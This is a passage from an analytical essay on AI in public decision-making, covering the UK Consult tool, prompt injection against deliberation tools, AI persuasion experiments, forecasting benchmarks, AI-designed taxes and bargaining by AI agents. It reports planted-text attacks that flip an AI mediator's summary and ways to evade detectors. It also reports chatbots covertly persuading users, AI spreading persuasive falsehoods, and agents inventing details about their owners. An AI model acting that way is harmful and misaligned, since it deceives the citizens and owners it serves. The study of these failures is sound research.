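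Getting people to take part may be harder than writing the text. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they already distrusted AI. The people who did join would then be unrepresentative, even if the AI treated them fairly. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators save a human mediator's time, but participants still have to read, write and come back.

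### Consultations that used AI

Governments have mostly used AI to sort public opinion, not to write compromises. The British government's tool Consult reads the free-text answers to a consultation and suggests themes. DSIT's *Consult*, the science and technology department's record of the tool, gives the example of a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, where the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Officials compare the themes with the responses and edit or discard some. Consult then counts how many responses mention each remaining theme.

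It was first used live in Scotland, on more than 2,000 responses about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations* (Horton, 2025) reports that the results were nearly identical to those of officials. Later that year, the Scottish Government introduced a bill to regulate the procedures.

A much bigger test followed in the Independent Water Commission's review of water company regulation in England and Wales, which received over 50,000 responses between February and April 2025. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The government then decided to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, and says Consult helped it decide faster.

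The government also says Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. These figures are not comparable, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. A fairer comparison uses the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned themes that were right with the share of right themes that were found. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. On this evidence, Consult sorts responses about as well as people do, and perhaps slightly better.

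It's harder to say whether the responses influenced the decision. The 22 hours come to about a second and a half for each of the 50,000 responses. Although software can analyse every submission equally thoroughly, the team also reviewed those from organisations that counted as "stakeholders" manually and in detail, to make sure it had considered their perspectives. Most other responses were probably only tallied.

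Officials appear to have used Consult again in 2026, in a national consultation on children's lives online that ran from 2 March to 26 May. The UK government's *SI1 Summary of evidence* says that they ran the tool around the halfway point, on about the first 12,000 responses, and used those themes to analyse the full set. Later responses were flagged in case they raised something new. Without such a check, a campaign that got its supporters to respond early could shape the categories used for everyone else's responses.

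In June the UK government (2026) announced that nine in ten parents backed a ban on social media for under-16s and called this overwhelming demand for action. The full response followed in July. Counting those parents did not require AI, and AI could not make them a representative sample, because anyone could fill in the form and people who want a ban have more reason to do so.

### Planting text in the machine's input

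A participant can try to manipulate a tool that processes citizens' opinions by submitting an "opinion" that tells the language model what to conclude. Gudiño-Rosero tested this in his dissertation, using opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. He replaced one person's opinion with planted text and checked whether the group statement still supported the same side.

With one small model and no defences, the planted text changed the statement's position in 57.9 percent of cases. It worked best when the group was evenly divided, which is also when a trustworthy summary matters most. Plain commands worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. The main problem is therefore that the model cannot reliably distinguish a participant's opinion from its operator's instructions, and its susceptibility to persuasion matters less.

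Gudiño-Rosero's defence has three layers. A detector removes suspicious submissions, another model reduces the rest to a position and a list of reasons, and the model that writes the statement learns to count the positions first. Together they cut the rate from 57.9 to 20.2 percent, but also changed the position of about 15 percent of statements that nobody had attacked.

Whether the defence reduces errors overall depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a share *r* of groups is attacked, and every change the defence makes to a clean statement is a mistake. The undefended system then gets 0.579*r* of its statements wrong, and the defended one gets 0.202*r* + 0.15(1 − *r*) wrong. The two are equal when *r* is about 28 percent, and below that share the defence adds more errors than it prevents. It may still be worth having, because the errors an attacker causes consistently favour one side,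 unlike random mistakes.

The tests did not include the Habermas Machine's election or the participants' own votes. Five people would probably notice a statement that contradicted most of their views, but fifty thousand respondents to a consultation would not, because none of them has read the other responses. For a lobbyist, planted text would be far cheaper than a campaign contribution. The detector also offers less protection than it appears to, because attackers can study any published detector and write text that evades it.

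### Informing voters and persuading them

AI can also help voters by giving them information. Gudiño-Rosero cites an experiment in California with BallotBot, a chatbot that answers questions about ballot measures. The chatbot improved voters' ability to answer complex questions by 18 percent, and less educated voters benefited strongly. In another study, chatbots greatly improved young people's knowledge of the parties' positions, among those without a party, but had only modest effects on how they meant to vote.

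In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models instructed to persuade changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders. British participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. Some of these debaters later returned for coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a non-political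 chat.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all conditions, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in the conversation, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. This should worry anyone who hopes AI will make public debate more accurate, because aiming only to persuade gives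 no reason to be truthful.

Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI also raised these donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity.

These effects require a dedicated conversation about the topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people while helping them with other tasks. In the study, 3,160 American voters used a chatbot similar to commercial ones for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began to argue covertly against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable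 from zero, although there was a small effect on a broader three-question scale. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert version failed partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Even among people who did receive a covert argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, which would lose a company customers.

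The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. AI is very persuasive when people give it their attention, but most people rarely do so on politics. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with the chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. The open conversation's 21-point effect would also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. At that rate, about three of the 21 points would remain. That could still decide a close referendum, especially if the conversations took place in the final week.

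The reassuring result about covert persuasion does not apply to an AI mediator, because in a mediated deliberation the topic always comes up and everyone has to read the AI's text closely to rank it. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements shifted opinion, but they were not trying to slant the statements, and whoever owns the mediator might. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. An auditor could test a mediator by submitting a set of opinions in which three people support a policy and two oppose it, then reversing the numbers and checking whether the mediator treats both majorities alike.

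## AI that predicts and designs policy: forecasting, tax and redistribution experiments

A whole group can endorse a statement written by an AI mediator without anyone learning whether the policy in it would work. To test whether AI predicts consequences better than people do, researchers have compared its forecasts with experts' forecasts and with the results of real trials. They have also let AI design taxes and sharing rules for small artificial economies.

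### Forecasting against experts

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI on ForecastBench, a continuing test that uses only questions whose answers are not yet known. Some questions come from data series, such as economic indicators and share prices. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many of these concern one-off events.

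ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 points, and the trend pointed to parity in November 2026. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July, a few months sooner than projected.

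Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on this year's questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also lists this caveat.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a ministry that bought a forecasting system without checking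 its record could get one much worse than an expert.

Matching the experts is less impressive when a good answer is already public. On its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which most policy questions don't have. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, tested whether any forecasters did better than copying that price. None of the 527 on the leaderboard that August, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, reliably did.

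Many superforecasters think AI is strong on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and finance, and weaker on geopolitics, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The near-tie on Metaculus, where people write the questions by hand, suggests that any such weakness no longer lowers the best bots' average scores much, though the superforecasters may be right about particular questions.

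Governments also need to forecast the effects of policies, which these tournaments mostly don't test. A minister considering a higher minimum wage wants to know how unemployment would differ with and without it, but only one of those futures will happen. A forecaster could predict next year's unemployment rate well from recent trends and still know very little about the effect of the wage increase. The best way to measure such an effect is usually a randomised trial, which applies a policy to some randomly chosen people and compares them with the rest.

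### Predicting the results of trials

Early tests of whether AI can predict trial results were promising but hard to interpret. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-4 to forecast the findings of one large behavioural study. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

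GPT-4 did less well on finer distinctions. *The AI interviewer* summarises a study in which GPT-4 simulated the participants in 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, a job training scheme might help young people but do nothing for older ones, and a government needs to know this to decide whom the scheme should cover. In another test on around 300 published field experiments, GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78 percent of the time, but *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that it did worse on studies about gender or conducted outside the West.

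Those field experiments were already published, so their results may have been in GPT-4's training data. Telling a model to ignore such results does not solve this. A test cited in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when models were only told to ignore the outcome.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, collected economics studies, nearly all randomised, whose results first appeared in 2026. Vivalt tested each model only on results released after its training data ended, so it could not have read about them. For each study, the model received the plan that the researchers had registered in advance and predicted the size of each effect without web access. The table shows the average squared error (lower is better) on papers released since May. The right-hand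 column covers the questions for which Vivalt could subtract the error that comes from the trials' limited samples.

| Forecast | All questions (21 papers) | Adjusted for sampling error (19 papers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict no effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
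| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

The units are squared standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies between people. The square roots of the figures in the right-hand column give a typical effect of about 0.20 standard deviations and a typical error for Astra of about 0.12. If pupils' test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a typical programme moves them by 3 points and Astra's forecast is typically off by 1.8. That error is large relative to the effect, but much smaller than guessing would produce. In older data on development programmes, Vivalt found that even predicting a study's result from all the other studies of the same policy gave a median error of 0.093 standard deviations. Astra's median error was 0.053, though on a different set of studies.

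The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. They gave ranges that were meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time, and the ranges did so about that often. The ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict. These estimates could be as useful to a government as the forecasts themselves, because they suggest where to spend money on a trial.

These results have three limitations. Vivalt's question-writing models drew 14,103 questions from the plans, but only 1,459 had a usable result that matched the question closely enough, and those may be the easier ones. The benchmarks in the table are mechanical rules, so comparing Astra with them doesn't show whether it would beat a finance ministry's economists. And most trials are small compared with national policy, so a model could predict a trial perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of a national law.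 Employers will hardly notice a wage subsidy for 500 workers, but if five million receive it, employers may cut pay and keep part of the subsidy.

### A redistribution rule that won votes

Prediction only helps to compare policies that somebody has already thought of. Before language models became good at forecasting, researchers at DeepMind tested whether an AI could invent a policy that people would choose. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022), volunteers played an online investment game for real money. Some players started with more money than others. Each chose how much to keep and how much to put into a shared fund, which grew and was then divided among the players. The AI had to find the rule for dividing the fund that most players would vote for.

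Learning directly from people would have taken far too many games, so the researchers trained simulated players to imitate how people had played and voted. The AI then tried out rules on them using reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a system repeats what earns a reward, in this case votes. Real players later tried the finished rule and a rival, and voted for the one they preferred.

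Suppose one rich player and three poorer ones put a total of 13 coins into the fund, which grows by 60 percent to 20.8. Three simple rules would divide it as follows.

| Player | Starts with | Puts in | Equal shares | In proportion to coins put in | In proportion to share of own money put in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich | 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Poorer, generous | 4 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
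| Poorer, generous | 4 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Poorer, gives nothing | 4 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |

Equal shares reward players who give nothing, and paying people according to how many coins they contribute favours those who started rich. The AI's rule made up for some of the initial inequality by rewarding people for how much they gave relative to what they had, and it gave little to free riders. It won a majority of the votes and was more popular than both the standard alternatives and rules that human players had designed.

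The example also shows why such a rule can win. In a vote between the last two columns, the two generous poorer players would outvote the rich one, and the fourth would have no reason to prefer either. Rewarding an AI for votes trains it to find rules that a majority likes, whether or not they are fair to the minority. The result seems reasonable to most people in this game, but the same method might treat a different minority badly.

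The rule would also be hard to turn into a tax. In the game, the system had exact data on how much each player started with. A tax office can see what people earn but not what they could have earned, so it can't tell a talented person who works little from a less talented one who works hard. Tax economists have worked on this problem for decades.

### The AI Economist

The economist Emmanuel Saez derived an influential formula for the best tax schedule under exactly this limitation. For the highest earners, the best rate on each extra dollar is

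*t* = (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *a* × *e*).

Here *e* is how strongly top earners' reported income responds when they keep more of each dollar, and *a* describes how top incomes are distributed. *g* is the government's value judgement about how much an extra dollar for a top earner matters compared with a dollar of public revenue.

If *a* is 1.5, *e* is 0.25 and the government gives no weight to extra money for top earners (*g* = 0), the best rate is 73 percent. The rate falls to 57 percent if the government values an extra dollar for them at half a dollar of public revenue (*g* = 0.5). It also falls to 57 percent if *g* stays at 0 but top earners respond twice as strongly to the tax (*e* = 0.5). Two finance ministers who both want 57 percent could therefore disagree about both how strongly top earners respond and how much weight their extra money deserves. Better prediction would narrow the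 estimate of *e*, but it couldn't settle what *g* should be.

Saez's formula needs an estimate of *e* and simplifies how people interact. The AI Economist, a project by researchers at the software company Salesforce, tried to do without the formula by having an AI learn a tax schedule in a simulated economy. Simulated workers with different skills gather materials, trade them and build houses to earn money. Each learns by trial and error how to get the most income for the least effort. An AI planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner also learns by trial and error, and its reward depends on how the whole economy does.

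This two-level set-up is difficult to train because each level keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. If the planner raises taxes, the workers change how they work, and the planner then has to learn from a different economy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the researchers dealt with this by training in two phases. The workers first learned to work under random taxes, and then the planner started learning alongside them.

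In a very simple economy where Saez's formula gives the exact answer, the planner found essentially the same schedule. In the richer simulation with four workers, its schedule scored 8 percent higher than a Saez schedule fitted to that economy on a welfare measure that gives more weight to the poor, and 12 percent higher on a second measure, equality multiplied by productivity. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16 percent gain on the second measure, from a schedule with a higher top tax rate than either Saez's or the American federal one.

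Researchers chose those measures, and a different choice would have changed the winner. In the 2020 simulation, the AI's tax schedule raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent compared with an economy without taxes. The researchers multiplied equality by productivity, which makes the AI's schedule about 31 percent better than no taxes (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). Someone who cares less about equality could raise it to a power *w* before multiplying, where *w* = 1 is the researchers' measure and a smaller *w* gives equality less weight.

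| Weight on equality (*w*) | Score of the AI's schedule (no taxes = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |

Below a weight of about 0.3, no taxes at all beats the AI's schedule. A planner trained with a weight that low would have learned to set lower taxes, and at zero it would have learned not to tax, because every tax in the simulation reduced productivity. The AI would have been equally skilful in each case. The same applies to how heavily a government counts harm to others, which a planner would also have to be given before it could optimise anything.

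### From the simulation to the state

The AI Economist's advantage shrank when people replaced the simulated workers. In the 2020 paper's experiment with paid online workers, the AI's tax schedule struck about the same balance between equality and productivity as Saez's, though it still did better on welfare weighted towards the poor. This is a decent result for a schedule developed in simulation, but the headline gain of 16 percent was measured on simulated workers, and people apparently respond to taxes differently.

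Language models could make simulated citizens more realistic. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million answers from people in 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, its simulated answers were 26 percent closer to the real distribution than those of the same model without this training. But *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns that such results do not show that a model can predict how people would respond to a policy. A simulated town could have exactly the right share of smokers at today's cigarette price and still be badly wrong about how many would quit after a tax rise. A government would need to know how many would quit, and nobody can check that prediction by comparing the simulated town with the real one as it is now.

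Vivalt's results suggest that asking a model directly for the effect of a policy already works fairly well. Simulated citizens may be better used to search thousands of possible schedules for a few promising ones, which a government could then test on real people.

More lifelike simulated citizens could still do only what the designers allow. According to the survey of reinforcement learning, the welfare results depend on people having no responses outside the model. Simulated workers can work less when taxes rise, but real top earners can also hire an accountant, move abroad or lobby for an exemption. Nobody in either simulation could pay for a campaign or threaten to close a factory, and no party could win an election by promising to repeal the tax. These experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether government by AI would answer less to money. In a real state, the people who stood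 to lose from the tax schedule would have a strong reason to argue about *w*.

The planner could also make an enormous number of attempts. It could try a tax schedule, measure the effect on equality and productivity, and then restart the same economy to try another. A government can't restart its economy, and it changes its tax system every few years, while wars, recessions and new technology change everything else. Some policies also take much longer to show results. If a nursery programme is meant to raise earnings at the age of 30, the system that designed it can't be evaluated on that goal for about 25 years.

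### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are known for arguing that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. Open-ended tasks have no agreed measure of success, so part of the work is deciding what counts as a good answer. Much of governing is open-ended. For example, deciding what a failing school system needs is harder to score than predicting next year's exam results.

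Their main evidence comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for AI use, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the researchers clearly rejected both of its papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

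The agents' mistakes resembled those seen in policies that fail slowly. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, they added caveats instead of changing their approach, and they finished with more than half the money unspent. A second model made almost all the same mistakes.

But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also already have successors, and people who expected such gaps to last have mostly been wrong recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. In a December 2024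 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, partly because he mistakenly expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. That gap closed in less than two years.

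But mathematics is unusually easy to check, because a proof that takes years to find can be verified step by step. Todd's other examples are mostly benchmark scores and company revenue, which are also easy to measure. His article also mentions that most people correctly forecast that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP and employment, which fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues that organisations adapt more slowly than the technology improves. The record is a good reason to expect AI to keep getting better at the checkable parts of government, such as forecasting the results of a trial, but it is much weaker evidence about the parts that are harder to check.

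Human politicians have no measured record on the open-ended parts either, so the lack of evidence for AI does not count in their favour. A minister who reforms pensions has usually left office before anyone knows whether the reform worked. Governments could collect some of the missing evidence quite cheaply. Before each pilot scheme, ministers, officials and several AI models could each forecast its effect, and the government could publish all the forecasts with the result. After a few dozen pilots, the government could directly compare AI with the people who make these decisions now, which neither the forecasting tournaments nor Vivalt's benchmarks allow.

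## Measuring harm to others and bargaining over it with AI agents

An AI planner can't weigh a factory's profit against its neighbours' health until somebody measures how much the smoke harms them. Economists have two classic remedies for such an externality. The government can charge for the harm, or the people involved can make a deal among themselves. Each remedy needs something that is usually missing and that AI might supply.

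### Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain

Suppose a factory gains $100,000 from polluting, and each of the 1,000 residents nearby loses $150. The residents lose $150,000 in all, so the town as a whole would be better off if the pollution stopped.

In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such activities by the amount of harm they do. A tax of 150 would make the factory stop, since polluting is worth only 100 to it. If polluting were worth 200, the factory would pay the tax and carry on, which would also be the better outcome. The tax authority doesn't need to know the factory's profits, but it needs a good estimate of the total harm. If it thought each resident lost only 0.09, it would set the tax at 90, and a factory that gains 100 from polluting would carry on.

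Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the residents could pay the factory to stop. Any payment between 100 and 150 leaves both sides better off, and no official has to estimate either figure. But the law has to be clear about who holds which right, and bargaining has to be cheap. If finding one another, agreeing on a price and signing a contract costs each of the 1,000 residents 0.1, that adds 100 to the factory's minimum price of 100. The residents would spend at least 200 to avoid a loss of 150, so the deal fails. If bargaining costs 0.001 each, the total is about 101 and the deal succeeds. The residents gain from a deal only if bargaining costs each of them less than 0.05.

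AI could administer Pigou's tax by combining air-sensor readings with hospital admissions data and adjusting the rate every hour as the wind changed. It could also support Coase's bargaining by giving every resident an AI negotiator that costs almost nothing.

### Krier's bargaining agents

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier argues for AI negotiators. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He distrusts central planners because only the people on a street know how much they need quiet or clean air.

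In his main example, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent broadcasts a high price for bringing diesel fumes into the street, and the truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero. Krier expects such a system to reprice an externality within seconds, whereas a city council might take five years to vote on a new rule.

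Others also expect bargaining costs to fall sharply. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics paper, predicts that agents will greatly reduce transaction costs in digital markets. Obadia (2026) writes in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA that AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

The one sizeable field test took place in June 2026 at a month-long pop-up village in northern California. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* announced the experiment, which was partly inspired by Krier's essay, and the institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reported the results. The participants had 239 agents working for them, and one of the agents' jobs was to negotiate introductions between people who might want to meet. The agents held 11,593 negotiations. The successful ones took a median of 4.9 seconds, but the two people concerned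 then took a median of 20 hours to both say yes.

The village also had problems that would matter more in a dispute over pollution. Some agents invented details about their owners. In a separate scheme, 82 AI personas divided $10,000 among community projects, and nobody asked the owners to confirm the result. The agents also used up AI credits that the whole village shared, which was a small externality. The test did not cover the hardest part of Krier's proposal, because no agent had to negotiate compensation for a harm and owners had little to gain by lying about what they wanted.

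Negotiations between AI agents can also fail because their tactics are incompatible, even when a deal would suit both owners. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that offers a discount only after three refusals, negotiating with another that walks away after two. Better programming should fix that, but it would not remove the residents' temptation to lie.

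### Residents who understate their harm

Suppose bargaining costs only 0.001 per resident, so the deal costs 101 in total. The agents ask each resident how much she loses from the smoke and divide the bill in proportion to the answers. If everyone is honest, each pays 0.101 to avoid a loss of 0.15.

A resident who claims to lose nothing pays nothing, and she still gets clean air if the others go ahead. Her lie hurts her only if it brings the total reported harm below 101. In that case, the total would have been barely above 101 had she been honest, and her share of the bill would have been almost 0.15, so she gives up almost nothing by lying. If the deal goes ahead despite her lie, she saves at least 0.101. She therefore does better by being honest only if she is almost certain that her answer is decisive, and in a group of 1,000 it almost never is. But once 327 residents reason this way,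 the remaining 673 report a total harm of just under 101, and the deal fails.

If all residents lost exactly 0.15 and everyone knew it, a contract that binds nobody unless everybody pays 0.101 would solve this, because each resident would know that her refusal would ruin the deal. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) notes that suitable payments are not hard to design when everyone's gains and losses are common knowledge.

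Real residents differ, though, since some have asthma and others work out of town all day. Suppose half lose 0.05 and half lose 0.25, which still averages 0.15. The first group won't pay 0.101, so the contract has to charge people according to their harm. The second group then has a reason to claim the lower figure, and if they all do, the agents can raise only 50.

Krier describes a personal agent as a tireless advocate for its owner. Such an agent would presumably understate the harm its owner causes others, and do so more convincingly than the owner could.

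### What the bargaining theorems prove

Private information can prevent worthwhile trades even between two people. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, no bargaining rules can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values it more, unless the rules bring in outside money or make somebody take part at an expected loss.

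Formally, the seller values an object at *v*₁, somewhere between *a*₁ and *b*₁, and the buyer values it at *v*₂, between *a*₂ and *b*₂. The two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap. *F*₁(*t*) and *F*₂(*t*) are the probabilities that the seller's and the buyer's values are at most *t*. The rules must make honesty each person's best strategy if the other is honest, and must leave nobody expecting a loss. Under these conditions, trade can happen exactly when *v*₂ is greater than *v*₁ only if an outsider contributes at least

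∫ (1 − *F*₂(*t*)) *F*₁(*t*) d*t*, taken from *a*₂ to *b*₁.

If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy averages 1/6. This equals the average gain from perfect trading, so the subsidy would use up the whole gain.

In the pollution case, the factory sells its right to pollute to a single neighbour. Polluting is worth *v*₁ to the factory, and clean air is worth *v*₂ to the neighbour. Under one simple set of rules, both name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the neighbour's price at least matches the factory's. The factory does best by asking for ⅔*v*₁ + ¼, and the neighbour by offering ⅔*v*₂ + 1/12, so they trade only when *v*₂ exceeds *v*₁ by at least ¼. If *v*₁ is 0.4 and *v*₂ is 0.6, the factory asks for about 0.52 and the neighbour offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited both.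 Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary rules do better on average in this case.

The loss is fairly small because the deals that fail are the ones with the least to gain, and the two sides still get about 84 percent of the possible benefit. The theorem also assumes that how much a person values the object does not depend on how much money she has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped this assumption and found realistic cases in which efficient trade is possible.

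Bargaining works much worse in large groups. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. If each person's valuation is private and independent of the others', the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile change falls toward zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, the change fails even though everyone knows it is worthwhile.

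The town shows why. Suppose each resident is equally likely to lose 0.05 or 0.25, independently of her neighbours. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the pollution stops if she reports the low figure and *p*₁ her average payment, and let *q*₂ and *p*₂ be the same for the high figure. A resident who loses 0.05 will take part only if

*p*₁ ≤ 0.05*q*₁.

A resident who loses 0.25 will admit it only if this leaves her no worse off than claiming 0.05, which means that

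*p*₂ ≤ *p*₁ + 0.25(*q*₂ − *q*₁).

In a large town, one report hardly affects the outcome, so *q*₁ and *q*₂ are almost the same number, *q*. The last term nearly disappears, and nobody pays much more than 0.05*q*. A town of 1,000 residents therefore raises about 50*q* on average, but the factory needs 100*q*. Both sides can be satisfied only if *q* is close to zero, so even the best possible scheme has practically no chance of producing a deal, although the harm almost certainly exceeds the factory's gain.

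Lehrer and Neeman extended this to cases in which neighbours' valuations resemble one another but people far apart know little about each other. If the rules treat people according to what they report and not who they are, such bargaining in large groups either leaves things almost as they were or forces some people to accept a loss. Their example is American oil. Landowners who share an oil field waste less of it if one operator runs the whole field. Everybody in the industry agreed on this, but by 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, owners had still not fully combined as many as 60 percent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 percent in Texas.

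To deter residents from demanding absurd sums, Krier proposes that they could form a "bargaining club", in which each privately enters the least she would accept and the software makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that residents would then do best to answer honestly, because everyone receives the same price and overstating a figure only risks the deal. Suppose that the residents have a right to clean air, and that pollution would do them 150 of harm in total but gain the factory 200. The factory should then pay them and pollute. But because everyone must receive the same price, the club has to ask for 0.25 each to satisfy the residents who lose most. That comes to 250, which is more than the factory's gain, so the deal fails even though everyone was honest.

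He also suggests charging people a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim, and making a group that blocks a project pay for what others lose. These measures could well work, but they are compulsory. The fee would also fall hardest on residents with asthma, whose high claims are true.

### What AI would have to know about people

The theorems hold however fast or clever the negotiators are, so AI can avoid their conclusions only by changing an assumption. The most promising one to change is that only a resident knows how much they lose.

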